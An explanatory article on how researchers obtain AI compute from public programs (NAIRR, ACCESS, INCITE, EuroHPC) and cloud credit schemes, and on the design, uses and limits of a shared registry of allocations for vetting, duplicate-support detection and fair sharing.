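# Shared registries of AI compute allocations across public programs and cloud providers

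## How researchers get computing time, and why the records are scattered

A shared registry of AI compute allocations would let one program that hands out computing time see what other programs have given the same research group. "Compute" means processing power. Training a large AI model takes many specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and many university labs cannot buy enough of them, so their researchers apply for time on machines that others own. Governments fund national programs, supercomputing centers hold their own competitions, and cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, give some of it to academics for free. One lab can draw on all of these in the same year, but each source keeps its own records and nobody routinely adds them up.

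A program grants a project an *allocation*, which is the right to use a set amount of computing for a set period. *Usage* is the computing the project has consumed, which may be less than its allocation. Public programs mostly count in GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour) or node-hours (one whole server, which may hold several GPUs, for one hour). Cloud companies count in money. A *cloud credit* lets a customer use a company's services for free up to a set amount, usually in dollars.

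### One lab and four sources

A professor, a postdoctoral researcher and a few PhD students in an AI lab at an American university might want to train a model that predicts how molecules behave. The professor leads the project and applies for computing time in her own name, which makes her the project's *principal investigator*, or PI.

Researchers can start with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a public-private effort under the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that combines computing from federally funded centers and companies. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. NAIRR opened as a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The paper also describes the next stage, a five-year, $35 million NSF award to the San Diego Supercomputer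 Center, which will run a NAIRR operations center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a project must have an AI component and finish its computing within 12 months, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States. Reviewers read a proposal of under three pages, and a committee matches successful proposals to machines. Applicants state their needs in whatever unit fits the resource: GPU-hours, node-hours, terabytes of storage, dollars, credits, or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). The professor receives GPU-hours on a university supercomputer and credits at Microsoft Azure, one of the clouds on offer in January 2026, when the contributions of Amazon and Google were paused. The supercomputing center and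 Microsoft are the *resource providers*, meaning the organizations that run the machines, while NAIRR decides who gets time on them.

NSF also funds ACCESS, an older kind of program that allocates time on academic computers to researchers in any field. Anyone from a graduate student upward may lead at least a small project if they work in the United States for a university, nonprofit, federal research center or company. ACCESS makes all but its largest awards in "ACCESS Credits", which are not cloud credits. The PI exchanges them for time on a particular machine, and that machine's resource provider may approve, change or refuse the exchange. Some machines are available through both ACCESS and NAIRR, so hours on one computer can fall under two programs. The imaginary lab does not use ACCESS, but the program's rules on who may read its records come up again below.

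For a much larger training run, the professor turns to the US Department of Energy. Its INCITE program (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) awards time on two supercomputers, Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The laboratories' computing centers, ALCF and OLCF, run the program jointly. It will allocate up to 60 percent of the available node-hours on both machines for 2027, according to OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026). INCITE expects to make awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on a machine and is open to teams anywhere in the world. For 2026, 143 proposals requested more than 141 million node-hours, and 75 projects won time (OLCF 2026). Each institution on a winning team must sign a user agreement with the center whose machine it will use before its researchers can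 log in.

Europe's equivalent is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a legal and funding body through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers. National centers, which it calls Hosting Entities, operate the machines. EuroHPC JU controls only part of the computing time, from 35 percent of capacity on the smaller systems to 50 percent on the larger ones, according to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. University labs can apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which grants node-hours for six months after peer review. *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), from the Czech national center IT4I, puts these grants at 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours.

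The American professor cannot apply for this herself, because applicants must belong to an organization in an EU member state or an associated country, and the United States is not on EuroHPC JU's published list. A collaborator at a Finnish university applies instead. An earlier call for AI projects (EuroHPC JU, 2024) required the PI to have an employment contract with the eligible organization lasting at least three months beyond the allocation. Under terms like those, the award is in the names of the Finnish colleague and university, regardless of who uses most of the hours.

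The lab's last source is a cloud company. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives research credits to full-time faculty, research staff and graduate students at accredited institutions. It caps a student's award at $5,000 and sets no cap for faculty and staff. AWS accepts applications from most of the world, but it funds only finite projects, such as a benchmark or a proof of concept, and not a lab's general work. One of the lab's PhD students proposes a benchmark, opens an AWS account with her university email address, and receives a few thousand dollars in credits to spend within a year. Google's *Application guidelines* allow a professor or postdoctoral researcher one award of up to $5,000, and a PhD student up to $1,000 a year. In both programs, the same company grants the credits and runs the machines, so it is both the program and the resource provider.

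The lab now gets computing time from four sources under three names. The allocations are in the professor's name at NAIRR and INCITE, the Finnish colleague's at EuroHPC, and the student's at AWS. Searching a registry for only the professor's name would miss half of them. A *group* here means the people whose compute a registry counts together, and whoever builds the registry has to decide whom to include. The student clearly belongs to the lab, but the Finnish colleague has a lab of her own, so her node-hours could count toward her lab, the American lab, or partly toward each.

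### Application, award and usage log

Each of these grants has three records that are easy to confuse. The *application* contains the lab's request, scientific plan, estimate of the computing required and list of team members. The *award* records what the program granted, to whom, on which machine and for how long. The *usage log* records what the project consumed, job by job, as the machines run.

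The amounts in applications, awards and usage logs can differ widely. AWS may grant less than an applicant requested, for instance to fund a small first trial of a new project. NAIRR's matching committee may change the quantity or move a project to another machine. After the award, a team may leave time unused because a student leaves or the code is not ready, and ACCESS projects forfeit whatever remains at the end of the allocation period. Adding up applications would therefore overstate what a group holds. A group's total can instead be the sum of its awards, which shows what it may use, or of its logged usage, as long as every program supplies the same kind of record.

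An ACCESS "award" can mean either credits or machine hours. A project first receives credits, usually half the limit for its size, with the other half available after a progress report. The PI then exchanges the credits for hours on one or more machines. Because the credits and hours are the same grant at two stages, a registry that listed both would count it twice.

An INCITE award looks more straightforward. The public fact sheets from INCITE (2026) give the PI, the co-investigators and their institutions, the site, the machine and the node-hours. One fact sheet lists 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora for a project to build AI models for RNA-targeted drugs, led by Jean-Philip Piquemal of Sorbonne University in Paris. OLCF's announcement of the same year's awards lists a project with the same subject, machine and number of hours under Anouar Benali of the company Qubit Pharmaceuticals, whom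 the fact sheet doesn't mention. The project may have changed hands between the two documents. Even so, a list of awards compiled by PI name from both would count the award twice, showing 2.6 million node-hours instead of 1.3 million.

### Why each program keeps its own set

No one designed these records to fit together. A program collects applications so its reviewers can choose among them, and it records awards to account for the time it has given out. Resource providers produce the usage logs, since only a machine's operator can meter it. Even a single EuroHPC grant produces records in two places, because the hosting center needs its own paperwork before it can open an account for a successful applicant. *EuroHPC Access*, from the HPC Vega center in Slovenia, describes a data protection form that researchers must complete and a login key that they must send in. NAIRR also divides responsibilities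 between the program and its providers. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* states that eligibility can vary by resource, and the NAIRR Pilot's 2024 *Frequently Asked Questions* leaves privacy and security to each provider.

Different units also keep the records separate. EuroHPC JU grants scientists node-hours, but its *AI Factories Access Calls* measure the largest awards to industry in GPU-hours. A program that never compares its figures with another program's has little reason to convert them into the other's unit.

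Some records are also confidential. For each award, ACCESS makes public the PI's name and institution and the project's title and abstract. The application and the reviewers' comments are confidential, and only the PI and co-PIs, reviewers without a conflict of interest, program staff, representatives of the resource providers, and NSF staff may read them. Anyone else, including an official at another program that is considering the same lab, would need the PI's permission.

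NAIRR shares applications more widely in one respect, because its matching committee includes a representative of every resource provider, including companies. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners. That option suggests that at least some researchers would rather not show their plans to a technology company, and a registry with cloud companies as members would face the same reluctance.

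Usage is usually visible to even fewer people. ACCESS users log in to a monitoring tool called XDMoD to see how efficiently their jobs run. In a cloud, the usage log is part of the customer's account and is used to calculate the customer's bill. Caltech's *AWS Promotional Credit program for Research* reminds winners of AWS credits that the account owner and the research group are responsible for cost, billing and security. The professor in the imaginary lab might have to ask her student how many of the AWS credits are left.

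Programs can learn about a lab's other computing by asking the applicant. ACCESS's *For Researchers* tells applicants to include information on any other computing resources available to them, and NAIRR's reviewers consider whether a project needs what NAIRR offers. But the answers depend on the applicant's memory and candor, and they go out of date. If the professor files her NAIRR proposal in March and wins INCITE time in November, an accurate statement in the proposal will be out of date by then.

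### What counts as a shared registry

A *shared registry* here means any arrangement that lets one program learn what others have allocated to the same group, whether or not the records are kept in one place. Participating programs could copy their awards into a common database, or they could leave the records where they are and build a lookup service. With a lookup service, a NAIRR reviewer would enter the professor's identifier, and each participating program would return her current awards. Two programs that regularly exchanged lists of awards would also have a small shared registry. A website where researchers can see only their own allocations would not qualify, because the programs learn nothing from it, although it would use much of the same technology.

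No registry covering both public programs and commercial clouds was publicly known as of early December 2026, though a few programs could have a private arrangement. Of the partial systems that exist, NAIRR comes closest on the commercial side because it allocates both federal machines and computing contributed by companies. Its new operations center is to build a single national portal. On the commercial side, NAIRR covers only what companies give through it, while AWS and Google also award research credits directly through separate programs with separate applications.

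In Europe, EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026) announced a single point of access to several of its supercomputers, which until then had each used their own procedures for identifying users and allocating time. The platform started in April 2026 with new projects only. Its web interface, MyEuroHPC, is meant to let users view and manage all their EuroHPC JU allocations across its systems, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. In the imaginary lab, the Finnish colleague would see her node-hours on one screen in her own account, but not the professor's time on Aurora or the student's AWS credits.

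## What a registry would be for, and the case for and against it

A registry could help programs vet the people who use a great deal of computing, avoid paying twice for the same work, and share scarce machine time fairly. Each use needs different records, so whoever builds a registry has to choose its purpose before deciding what to collect.

### Vetting, duplicate support and fair shares

Vetting means checking a large user for safety or security risks, such as a hidden link to a foreign military. A reviewer has to know who controls the account and how much computing that person or organization can use in total. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what a cloud company might ask its largest AI customers for, including proof of incorporation, a tax number, and the names of directors and "beneficial owners", meaning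 the people who control the customer or own at least a quarter of it. The cloud company would also record the purpose of the computing and watch for usage that outgrew the stated project. A university lab has no shareholders, so a reviewer would look at its members, funders and collaborators instead. Vetting also needs figures on paid computing, because a lab can train a model equally well with GPU-hours it buys or receives for free.

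Amounts matter much less for detecting duplicate support. A reviewer needs each project's title, abstract, work plan and dates, and ideally any applications still under review elsewhere, to notice an overlap before the second award. The professor in the imaginary lab might train her molecule model on Aurora while her student tests it on AWS. Those two grants support one line of research without duplicating any calculation, but a reviewer could tell that only from a description of the work.

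Fair sharing matters because there is too little computing to meet demand. INCITE turned down nearly half of its proposals for 2026. A program choosing between two good proposals might prefer the lab that has little computing elsewhere, but it would need to know each lab's total. That total would have to include university-owned clusters, or a lab with many GPUs of its own would appear to have little computing. National policy can be made without identifying individual labs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments use aggregated, anonymized usage data to see how computing is distributed, and gives NAIRR as an example of where this could help. Such statistics should also cover rejected applicants and researchers who never applied, but lists of awards omit both groups.

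A registry built for one of these jobs may do another badly. A registry of only the largest users, built for vetting, would miss two small awards for the same benchmark and would not show who has too little compute. Anonymous totals would help a policymaker but be useless for vetting. One use can also make the data less reliable for another. If a large total counts against a lab in the next competition, the lab has a reason to leave things out, and a safety reviewer who relies on the same entries would miss whatever it omitted.

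### The safety argument

The case for sharing records between rival cloud companies rests mainly on vetting. Applied to research grants, it has four steps:

1. Projects that use a large amount of computing warrant closer review.
2. The size of each grant determines whether that review happens.
3. One group can hold several grants that each fall below the trigger.
4. Reviewers therefore need the group's total.

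Egan and Heim were the first to argue that the US government should require know-your-customer (KYC) checks, like those that banks carry out, on any cloud customer whose computing passed a set threshold. They expected some customers to break a large project into pieces that each stayed below the threshold. This resembles "structuring" in banking, where customers split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 at which a bank must file a report. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies share information to spot a customer buying from several of them. The following year, Heim and colleagues described how a cloud company could measure each customer's computing from records it already keeps for billing.

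**Large computing and risk.** Heim and colleagues expect new AI capabilities, and the risks that come with them, to appear first in the models that take the most computing to train. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide compute registry as part of a system for pausing AI development. They call compute an indirect proxy for risk, but prefer it to tests of a model's abilities because officials can measure it early and because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for. They concede that better algorithms will keep reducing the computing a capable model needs, so any fixed threshold will go out of date.

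The size of an allocation is less closely linked to AI development in academic computing. A very large award may go to a climate or jet engine simulation that produces no AI model. Cloud companies don't normally look at a customer's code or data, so they have to guess what the customer is doing from signs such as network traffic and power use. Staff at a public program have read the project's scientific plan, so they can choose projects for review by subject, which is a better basis than size.

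Few rules in force use the amount of compute to trigger a safety review or report. The public programs described above judge eligibility, scientific merit or need, and none of the rules covered there sets a compute level at which a safety review begins. For commercial clouds, a US executive order of October 2023 called for reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In January 2024, partly to implement that order, the Department of Commerce proposed rules for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, as Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policies, still listed the rules as unfinished in a copy from March 2025.

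The government has since repealed the executive order, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most countries and let providers exceed the caps if they met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). A program that wanted to use combined totals for safety would therefore have to write its own trigger first.

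**Several grants below the trigger.** This can clearly happen without any intent to hide compute, since the imaginary lab has four sources for ordinary reasons. It is harder to say how often such grants add up to something large. Egan and Heim expected most cloud customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it.

A registry would also change the outcome in only a limited range of cases. For a group with four grants, the largest would have to be between a quarter of the trigger and the trigger itself. Below a quarter, the four grants together can't reach the trigger, and above the trigger, the largest grant alone is enough to start a review. Heim and colleagues use similar reasoning about leading AI companies. Each new generation of models takes roughly ten times the computing of the last, so a company trying to stay under a threshold set just above today's models would have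 to split its work among more than ten providers. They doubt that many customers could find ten with enough capacity.

Even if the other steps in the case for a registry hold, a program could manage without one by lowering its own review trigger instead of tracking each group's total. If no group holds more than four grants, reviewing every grant above a quarter of the original trigger will catch every group whose total exceeds the original trigger. The program would also conduct some unnecessary reviews, mostly of groups with one medium-sized grant and little else. For a program that makes a few dozen large awards a year, those reviews may well cost less than a shared database.

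A total can also overstate what a group could build. Large training runs need thousands of chips close together, and the professor can't join Aurora to a computer in Finland, though she could train a model partway on one machine, save it, and continue on another. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A thousand GPUs running for a week and ten GPUs running for almost two years both come to 168,000 GPU-hours, but only the first looks like an attempt to train a large model quickly.

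### A 2026 proposal to audit cloud customers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) has the most detailed recent plan for counting each customer's computing, though it concerns export controls rather than research grants. It describes ten ways the US could check compliance with its limits on AI chip exports, and Avellar and Grunewald think all ten could be working within about a year. One is the "compute provisioning audit", which checks the total computing a cloud company provides to each customer. This audit would be useful if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that enforces the controls, let foreign cloud companies buy US chips only on condition that they limit what they supply to customers outside the United States.

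The cloud company would carry out four steps:

1. It collects the logs that show which machines each customer had, along with billing or usage records, and links them to the customer's identifier.
2. It converts the records into operations, using the formula *compute = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips*.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs for the period and checks the result against the hours it billed.
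4. It reports each customer's total to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year, with supporting records.

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer achieves. Suppose a customer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days at 40 percent utilization, and each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. The formula gives about 10²⁴ operations. A company that can't measure utilization could assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use.

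Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits "Medium" for effectiveness, their term for a method that gives meaningful assurance but that a sophisticated actor could get around. They based the rating on their own judgment and did not test the method. They also call the audits relatively invasive and suggest limiting them to customers in high-risk countries who use more than a certain number of GPU-hours in a quarter, but they don't specify the number.

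A customer could avoid the audits by spreading its work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that the audits would probably need a platform where providers share information, much as banks share signs of fraud. This is the closest their proposal comes to a shared registry. They leave most of the platform's design open, including who would run it and how it would recognize one customer behind two accounts. BIS could combine the providers' reports itself if the identifiers in them matched. But because the reports are twice-yearly, a customer could start and finish a 90-day training run between two of them.

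When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, BIS did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud. In November 2026 it issued an interim rule to stop Chinese firms from renting access to chips they cannot buy, as Haslam reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already described limits on remote access as a shift from blocking chip shipments to managing how much computing a user accumulates over time. Officials need totals across providers to manage accumulation, so interest in combining providers' records may grow. But an audit of what foreign clouds supply to non-US customers would cover nothing that the imaginary American lab holds. A research registry could borrow the method, especially the use of operations as a common unit, but would need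 a separate justification.

### Objections to counting researchers' compute

Some dangerous work needs little computing. Avellar and Grunewald concede that the computing required for some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, "may not be exceptionally large". Egan and Heim made a similar point in 2023 about existing models that could help someone design chemical weapons. They deliberately left such models out because a threshold low enough to catch them would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to use. Both pairs treat compute checks as one layer among several. That answer is fair for a cloud company, which has little else to go on, but weaker for a public program, which could ask every applicant about hazardous uses, however small the request.

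A second objection is that academic totals are tiny beside commercial ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies have enough computing power to build the most advanced systems. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days, or roughly 130 million GPU-hours. The table compares that run with some of the largest grants a lab could win from three of the sources described earlier. It assumes six GPUs in each Aurora node, four in each EuroHPC node and a cloud price of $4 per GPU-hour. It also counts every GPU as equal to an H100, which probably overstates the public machines' computing power.

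| Grant | GPU-hours | Share of a 10²⁶-operation run |
|---|---|---|
| INCITE, 2 million node-hours on Aurora | 12 million | 9% |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, 90,000 node-hours | 360,000 | 0.3% |
| AWS student credits, $5,000 | 1,250 | 0.001% |
| All three together | 12.4 million | 9.5% |

The real gap with industry is probably wider, because the 10²⁶ threshold sat slightly above the largest models of early 2024, and Egan and Heim reported that the computing used for training was doubling every six to 12 months. The table also shows that adding up a lab's grants reveals little when one grant dominates. The two smaller grants raise the lab's total by 3 percent, so a reviewer who saw only the INCITE award would already know about nearly all of that total.

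The objection is much weaker at lower thresholds. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. By the same arithmetic, that is about 130,000 H100-hours, well within reach of an academic lab. Three grants of 50,000 GPU-hours from three programs would together exceed it, though each is far below it. The safety case for a research registry is therefore much stronger for particular fields, with thresholds set for each, than for the giant general-purpose models that Egan and Heim had in mind.

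Monitoring might also put people off legitimate research. NAIRR already lets applicants hide their plans from its private partners, and a lab might skip a useful grant if the award would draw attention to its other work. Egan and Heim warn that customers who value privacy could move to countries with lighter rules, and Heim and colleagues worry that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller organizations. Their main reply is to exempt small users by applying checks only above a high threshold. The cloud company would rely on billing records and similar data without reading anyone's code.

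A research registry can't give quite the same assurance, because it has to record small grants to find out whether they add up to a large total. It could still leave out the smallest. If it recorded only grants of at least 5,000 GPU-hours, a group with four unrecorded grants would have less than 20,000 GPU-hours missing from the registry, and a reviewer using the biological trigger could allow for that by starting reviews at 110,000 GPU-hours. Most student cloud credits would then never enter the registry. Two small awards for the same benchmark would also be left out, so a program that also wanted to catch duplicate support would still have to collect records of small awards.

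## What each program records and publishes today

Programs and their resource providers already keep most of the award details and usage logs that a registry would need, but they differ widely in what they publish. INCITE lists each project's principal investigator and node-hours online, while a student's cloud credits may be known only to the student and the cloud provider.

### NAIRR's award list

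NAIRR now publishes more about each award than it first planned. In its 2024 instructions to applicants, the NAIRR Pilot said it would post the PI's name and affiliation and the project's title and abstract. By September 2025, the list of items to be shown on the website also included "allocated resources," according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, slides for applicants by Michael and Middelkoop (2025) of the university networking consortium Internet2.

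That wording does not guarantee that an entry will include an amount. NAIRR uses "resource" for a machine or service, such as the Delta GPU system in Illinois, so an entry could name Delta without giving the number of hours. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the new operations center, describes the website as listing awards, principal investigators and abstracts, and does not mention quantities.

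Some amounts are published elsewhere. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that Nobel laureate David Baker's project received 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a supercomputer in Texas. That figure is ambiguous because "hours" could mean GPU-hours or node-hours. A sample request in Michael and Middelkoop's slides uses four GPUs per Lonestar GPU node, so 5,000 node-hours would equal 20,000 GPU-hours. A registry builder can use the public list to confirm that a lab has a NAIRR award, but should plan to get the amount and its unit from the program.

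The program does have that information. According to the NAIRR Pilot, its Allocations Working Group manages requests and awards and coordinates usage reporting. NSF's call for bids mentions a "database of allocated projects" that the pilot's teams maintain. Applicants must list every team member, including students, with each person's title, affiliation and role, and the online form has a place for supporting grants and their numbers. The professor's PhD student would therefore appear in NAIRR's application files but not on its public list, which names only the PI.

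Calculating a lab's NAIRR total can require adding up several awards. Michael and Middelkoop note that a researcher may have several active projects at once and can request a supplement to an existing allocation. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 FAQ set no upper limit on requests, either for one machine or across several. Some awards are not for machine time. One of the sample requests is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to answer questions on a website with about a million monthly users. A registry meant to track who can train large models would probably leave that award out, although the request would go through the same process as one for GPU-hours.

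### What the new operations center must do

NSF's call for bids sets deadlines for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, counted from the award in September 2026. NSF can still revise them:

- **About December 2026:** a detailed plan for the first two years, including the design of the new portal.
- **About March 2027:** an updated plan for measuring how NAIRR performs.
- **About September 2027:** the new portal replaces the pilot's website, and the center submits its plan for handling allocations and user support.
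- **About September 2028:** the center completes any handover from the pilot's teams, and NSF reviews its work.

The pilot's own teams keep the database of allocated projects for now, and the center coordinates with them. The center's plan for allocations may propose new methods and teams, a continuing role for the existing ones, or a mixture. Any transfer must take at least six months after NSF approves it. If the center takes the full year to write its plan, the transfer of the database will not finish before about March 2028. Until then, anyone who wants to connect NAIRR to a registry will have to work with both the pilot's allocations team and the center in San Diego.

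The new portal must let people see information about NAIRR's usage, and NSF gives abstracts, scientific fields and institutions as examples. A page of national statistics would satisfy that requirement without showing how much any one PI holds. The duties NSF lists for the portal and for allocations cover only NAIRR's own resources and do not include collecting information on what a lab has at INCITE or has received directly from a cloud company.

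The plan due in September 2027 is still the best opportunity to introduce a registry in the American system. The center will already be deciding how to run the request form and database, so adding a field for a researcher's other allocations would take little extra work. NSF also expects the center to set security requirements for NAIRR's users. Those requirements could support the vetting described in the previous section, though NSF does not connect them to the amount of computing a user holds.

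### ACCESS and its usage warehouse

ACCESS publishes the PI, institution, title and abstract of each project, along with information about its approved allocations. It compares this to NSF's practice of publishing the abstracts and dollar amounts of its research grants. Visitors to the ACCESS website can search and filter a list of current projects. A PI may appear in the list several times, because ACCESS generally allows a separate project for each peer-reviewed grant a researcher holds.

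ACCESS's usage records are fuller still. XDMoD, the monitoring tool mentioned earlier, draws on a data warehouse, a database run by a team at the University at Buffalo. *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the database combines award data from XRAS, the software that handles ACCESS requests, with usage reports and job logs from the resource providers. Its oldest data are from January 2004. The slide presentation *ACCESS Metrics* (Weeden, 2024) lists users, PIs, organizations, projects, allocations and NSF's public data on grants among the database's contents. For ACCESS machines, then, one database already connects the award to the computing that the project used, and it converts usage on different machines to a common unit.

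Access to this data depends on the user's account. Anyone can view summaries of usage, allocations and job performance without signing in, but many of the tools for detailed analysis require an account, according to ACCESS's *Obtaining an Account*. PIs can see the jobs of everyone in their group, according to ACCESS's introductory page on XDMoD. The staff who support researchers at each university can filter usage by institution, look up individual projects and PIs, and export the charts, according to ACCESS's help pages. White and colleagues also describe a tool for querying the warehouse from a Python program.

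Even XDMoD's warehouse has gaps, although if every program had one like it, building a registry would mostly mean connecting them. One gap comes from *science gateways*, websites where researchers run standard calculations without their own accounts on the supercomputer. All of a gateway's batch jobs run under one shared account, so the supercomputer's log does not show who ran each job. White and colleagues counted 35,185 people who ran jobs through gateways between September 2022 and December 2023, three times the number who ran batch jobs directly. That count is too low because 13 of the 25 gateways provided no information on their users, though it also counts some people twice because the gateways have no common login.

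The missing names are a smaller gap than they appear, because gateway jobs used only 3 percent of ACCESS's batch computing in the period. Spread evenly over the known users, that is about 3,500 hours each on one processor core, far too little to train a large model. A registry built for vetting could therefore ignore most gateway use, but one built to study who benefits from public computing would miss most of the people if it did the same.

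The second way around ACCESS is to sign up directly for the Open Science Pool, which provides capacity for large numbers of small, separate jobs and involves much more computing than the first. White and colleagues put the pool's output at hundreds of millions of core-hours, of which ACCESS allocations accounted for about 53,000 in 16 months. A search of ACCESS allocations alone would therefore miss nearly all of the pool's computing, though such jobs are poorly suited to training a large AI model.

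XDMoD also does not reliably show which projects involve AI. White and colleagues suspected that AI explained the rapid growth in GPU jobs that used Python, but they had the data for only one GPU system, Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh. GPUs also run older kinds of scientific computing, such as molecular simulations. A registry that counted only AI computing would have to check each project's abstract. This is easier for NAIRR, which accepts only AI projects.

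### Usage data from outside ACCESS

The Buffalo team also collects data on machines that ACCESS does not allocate. Under ACCESS's draft instructions from September 2023, operators of university clusters that NSF helped pay for must send their job logs every day, along with each user's username, full name and organization. The project's PI and the user's ORCID iD, a persistent identifier for an individual researcher, are listed only as "desirable". The combined data go to NSF staff.

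For a registry, the main weakness of this arrangement is that naming the PI is optional. Suppose the imaginary professor's student runs 10,000 GPU-hours on a campus cluster. The log would include the student's name and university, but without the PI's name, nobody could tell from it which lab to add the hours to. Requiring the PI's name, which is now only "desirable", would fix this for new projects but give the universities more work.

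Weeden's 2024 presentation lists more sources, including the NAIRR Pilot, the Frontera supercomputer in Texas, the Open Science Pool, campus systems and CloudBank, an NSF-supported service through which researchers use commercial clouds. One university team was therefore receiving data about several public programs and some commercial cloud use, the closest thing to raw material for a shared registry among the U.S. arrangements described here. But the team collects the data to measure how the systems perform, and Weeden does not specify whether the CloudBank and NAIRR data identify individual PIs. The data would serve as a registry only if, say, a NAIRR reviewer could use them to look up what compute a particular lab had elsewhere.

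### Award lists at the Department of Energy and abroad

INCITE's fact sheets already contain most of what a registry needs, including the node-hours on each machine. The Department of Energy's other large program, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), publishes a yearly list of awards with the PI, institution, title and node-hours. INCITE awards follow the calendar year, while ALCC awards run from July to June. Adding the two lists for "2026" without checking the dates could combine allocations that overlap for only six months.

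EuroHPC JU lists its awarded projects on its website, with the system and number of node-hours for each. A registry could copy the awards from that site but would have to ask each hosting center for its usage logs. Responsibility is similarly divided in the UK's AI Research Resource, where universities run the first two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

In Canada, even a complete list of awards can understate how much computing researchers use. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada runs a yearly competition for large allocations and announces the results, but faculty members can also use the national clusters at a lower priority without entering. A lab that relied on this default access could use a lot of computing and never appear among the winners, so a registry would also need the Alliance's usage logs.

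### Cloud credits with and without a public program

What records exist of a cloud credit award depends on how the credits reach the lab. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits through NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships", in which companies work closely with the research teams they support. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* lists drug discovery, new materials and chip design as the subjects, and says projects run from October 2025 to June 2026. If the imaginary professor had won these credits for her molecule model, NAIRR's listing rules would have applied to her as to any other PI, and both NAIRR and Microsoft would have had a record of the award.

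CloudBank is also an intermediary between researchers and cloud companies. It lets researchers spend NSF grant money on commercial clouds, so its accounts can include computing that a lab pays for as well as credits it receives for free. According to SDSC (2024), CloudBank's role in the NAIRR pilot extends the service beyond its earlier base of researchers with NSF computer science grants. This makes CloudBank a useful partner for a registry but also creates a risk of double counting. If NAIRR awards a lab $20,000 in credits and CloudBank manages the account, both could report the same $20,000 to the registry.

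The student's AWS credits take neither route, and neither do Google's research credits or the support that Microsoft and Nvidia give some academics directly. NAIRR, ACCESS and CloudBank don't record these awards. A company may publicize a few successful projects, but that isn't enough to calculate a lab's total.

The company, however, has records that a public program lacks. If the professor held Azure credits from NAIRR, more credits directly from Microsoft, and a paid Azure account, Microsoft could add up all three once it had recognized them as hers. NAIRR would know about the credits it awarded and her hours on a university supercomputer, but neither organization would have her total. The professor is best placed to supply it, which is why some programs rely on applicants to report their other computing.

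### What applicants must report about other computing

ACCESS generally advises applicants to mention other computing resources, but requires it only for its largest awards, known as "Maximize". ACCESS's *Prepare Requests* requires applicants for these awards to describe the computers available on their campus and any allocations from other programs, such as INCITE, and to explain why those machines are unavailable or insufficient for the proposed work. Reviewers can reject a proposal that omits this information.

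The instructions for the three smaller sizes do not require applicants to list their other computing. The smallest, "Explore", needs little more than an abstract and a CV, though a graduate student must also upload a signed letter from an advisor or proof of an NSF graduate fellowship. Omitting the list is a reasonable way to save effort on small awards, but it means ACCESS does not ask for the information in the cases where several modest grants might add up to a large total.

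The Maximize statement has limits as a source of data. Applicants write it as ordinary text in a document of up to 10 pages, with no set fields for the amount, machine or dates. The named examples are all public systems, so an applicant who followed them closely might describe her Aurora award in detail and not think to mention her student's AWS credits. The document is also confidential, like the rest of the application.

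In its review guidance, ACCESS tells reviewers to judge whether the applicant "adequately describes" other resources, but doesn't tell them to compare the description with another program's records. A reviewer could look up an INCITE award in a few minutes, but checking for cloud credits would be much harder without the cloud provider's help. Reviewers who don't check have to rely on what applicants report, and applicants may have a reason to understate what they hold.

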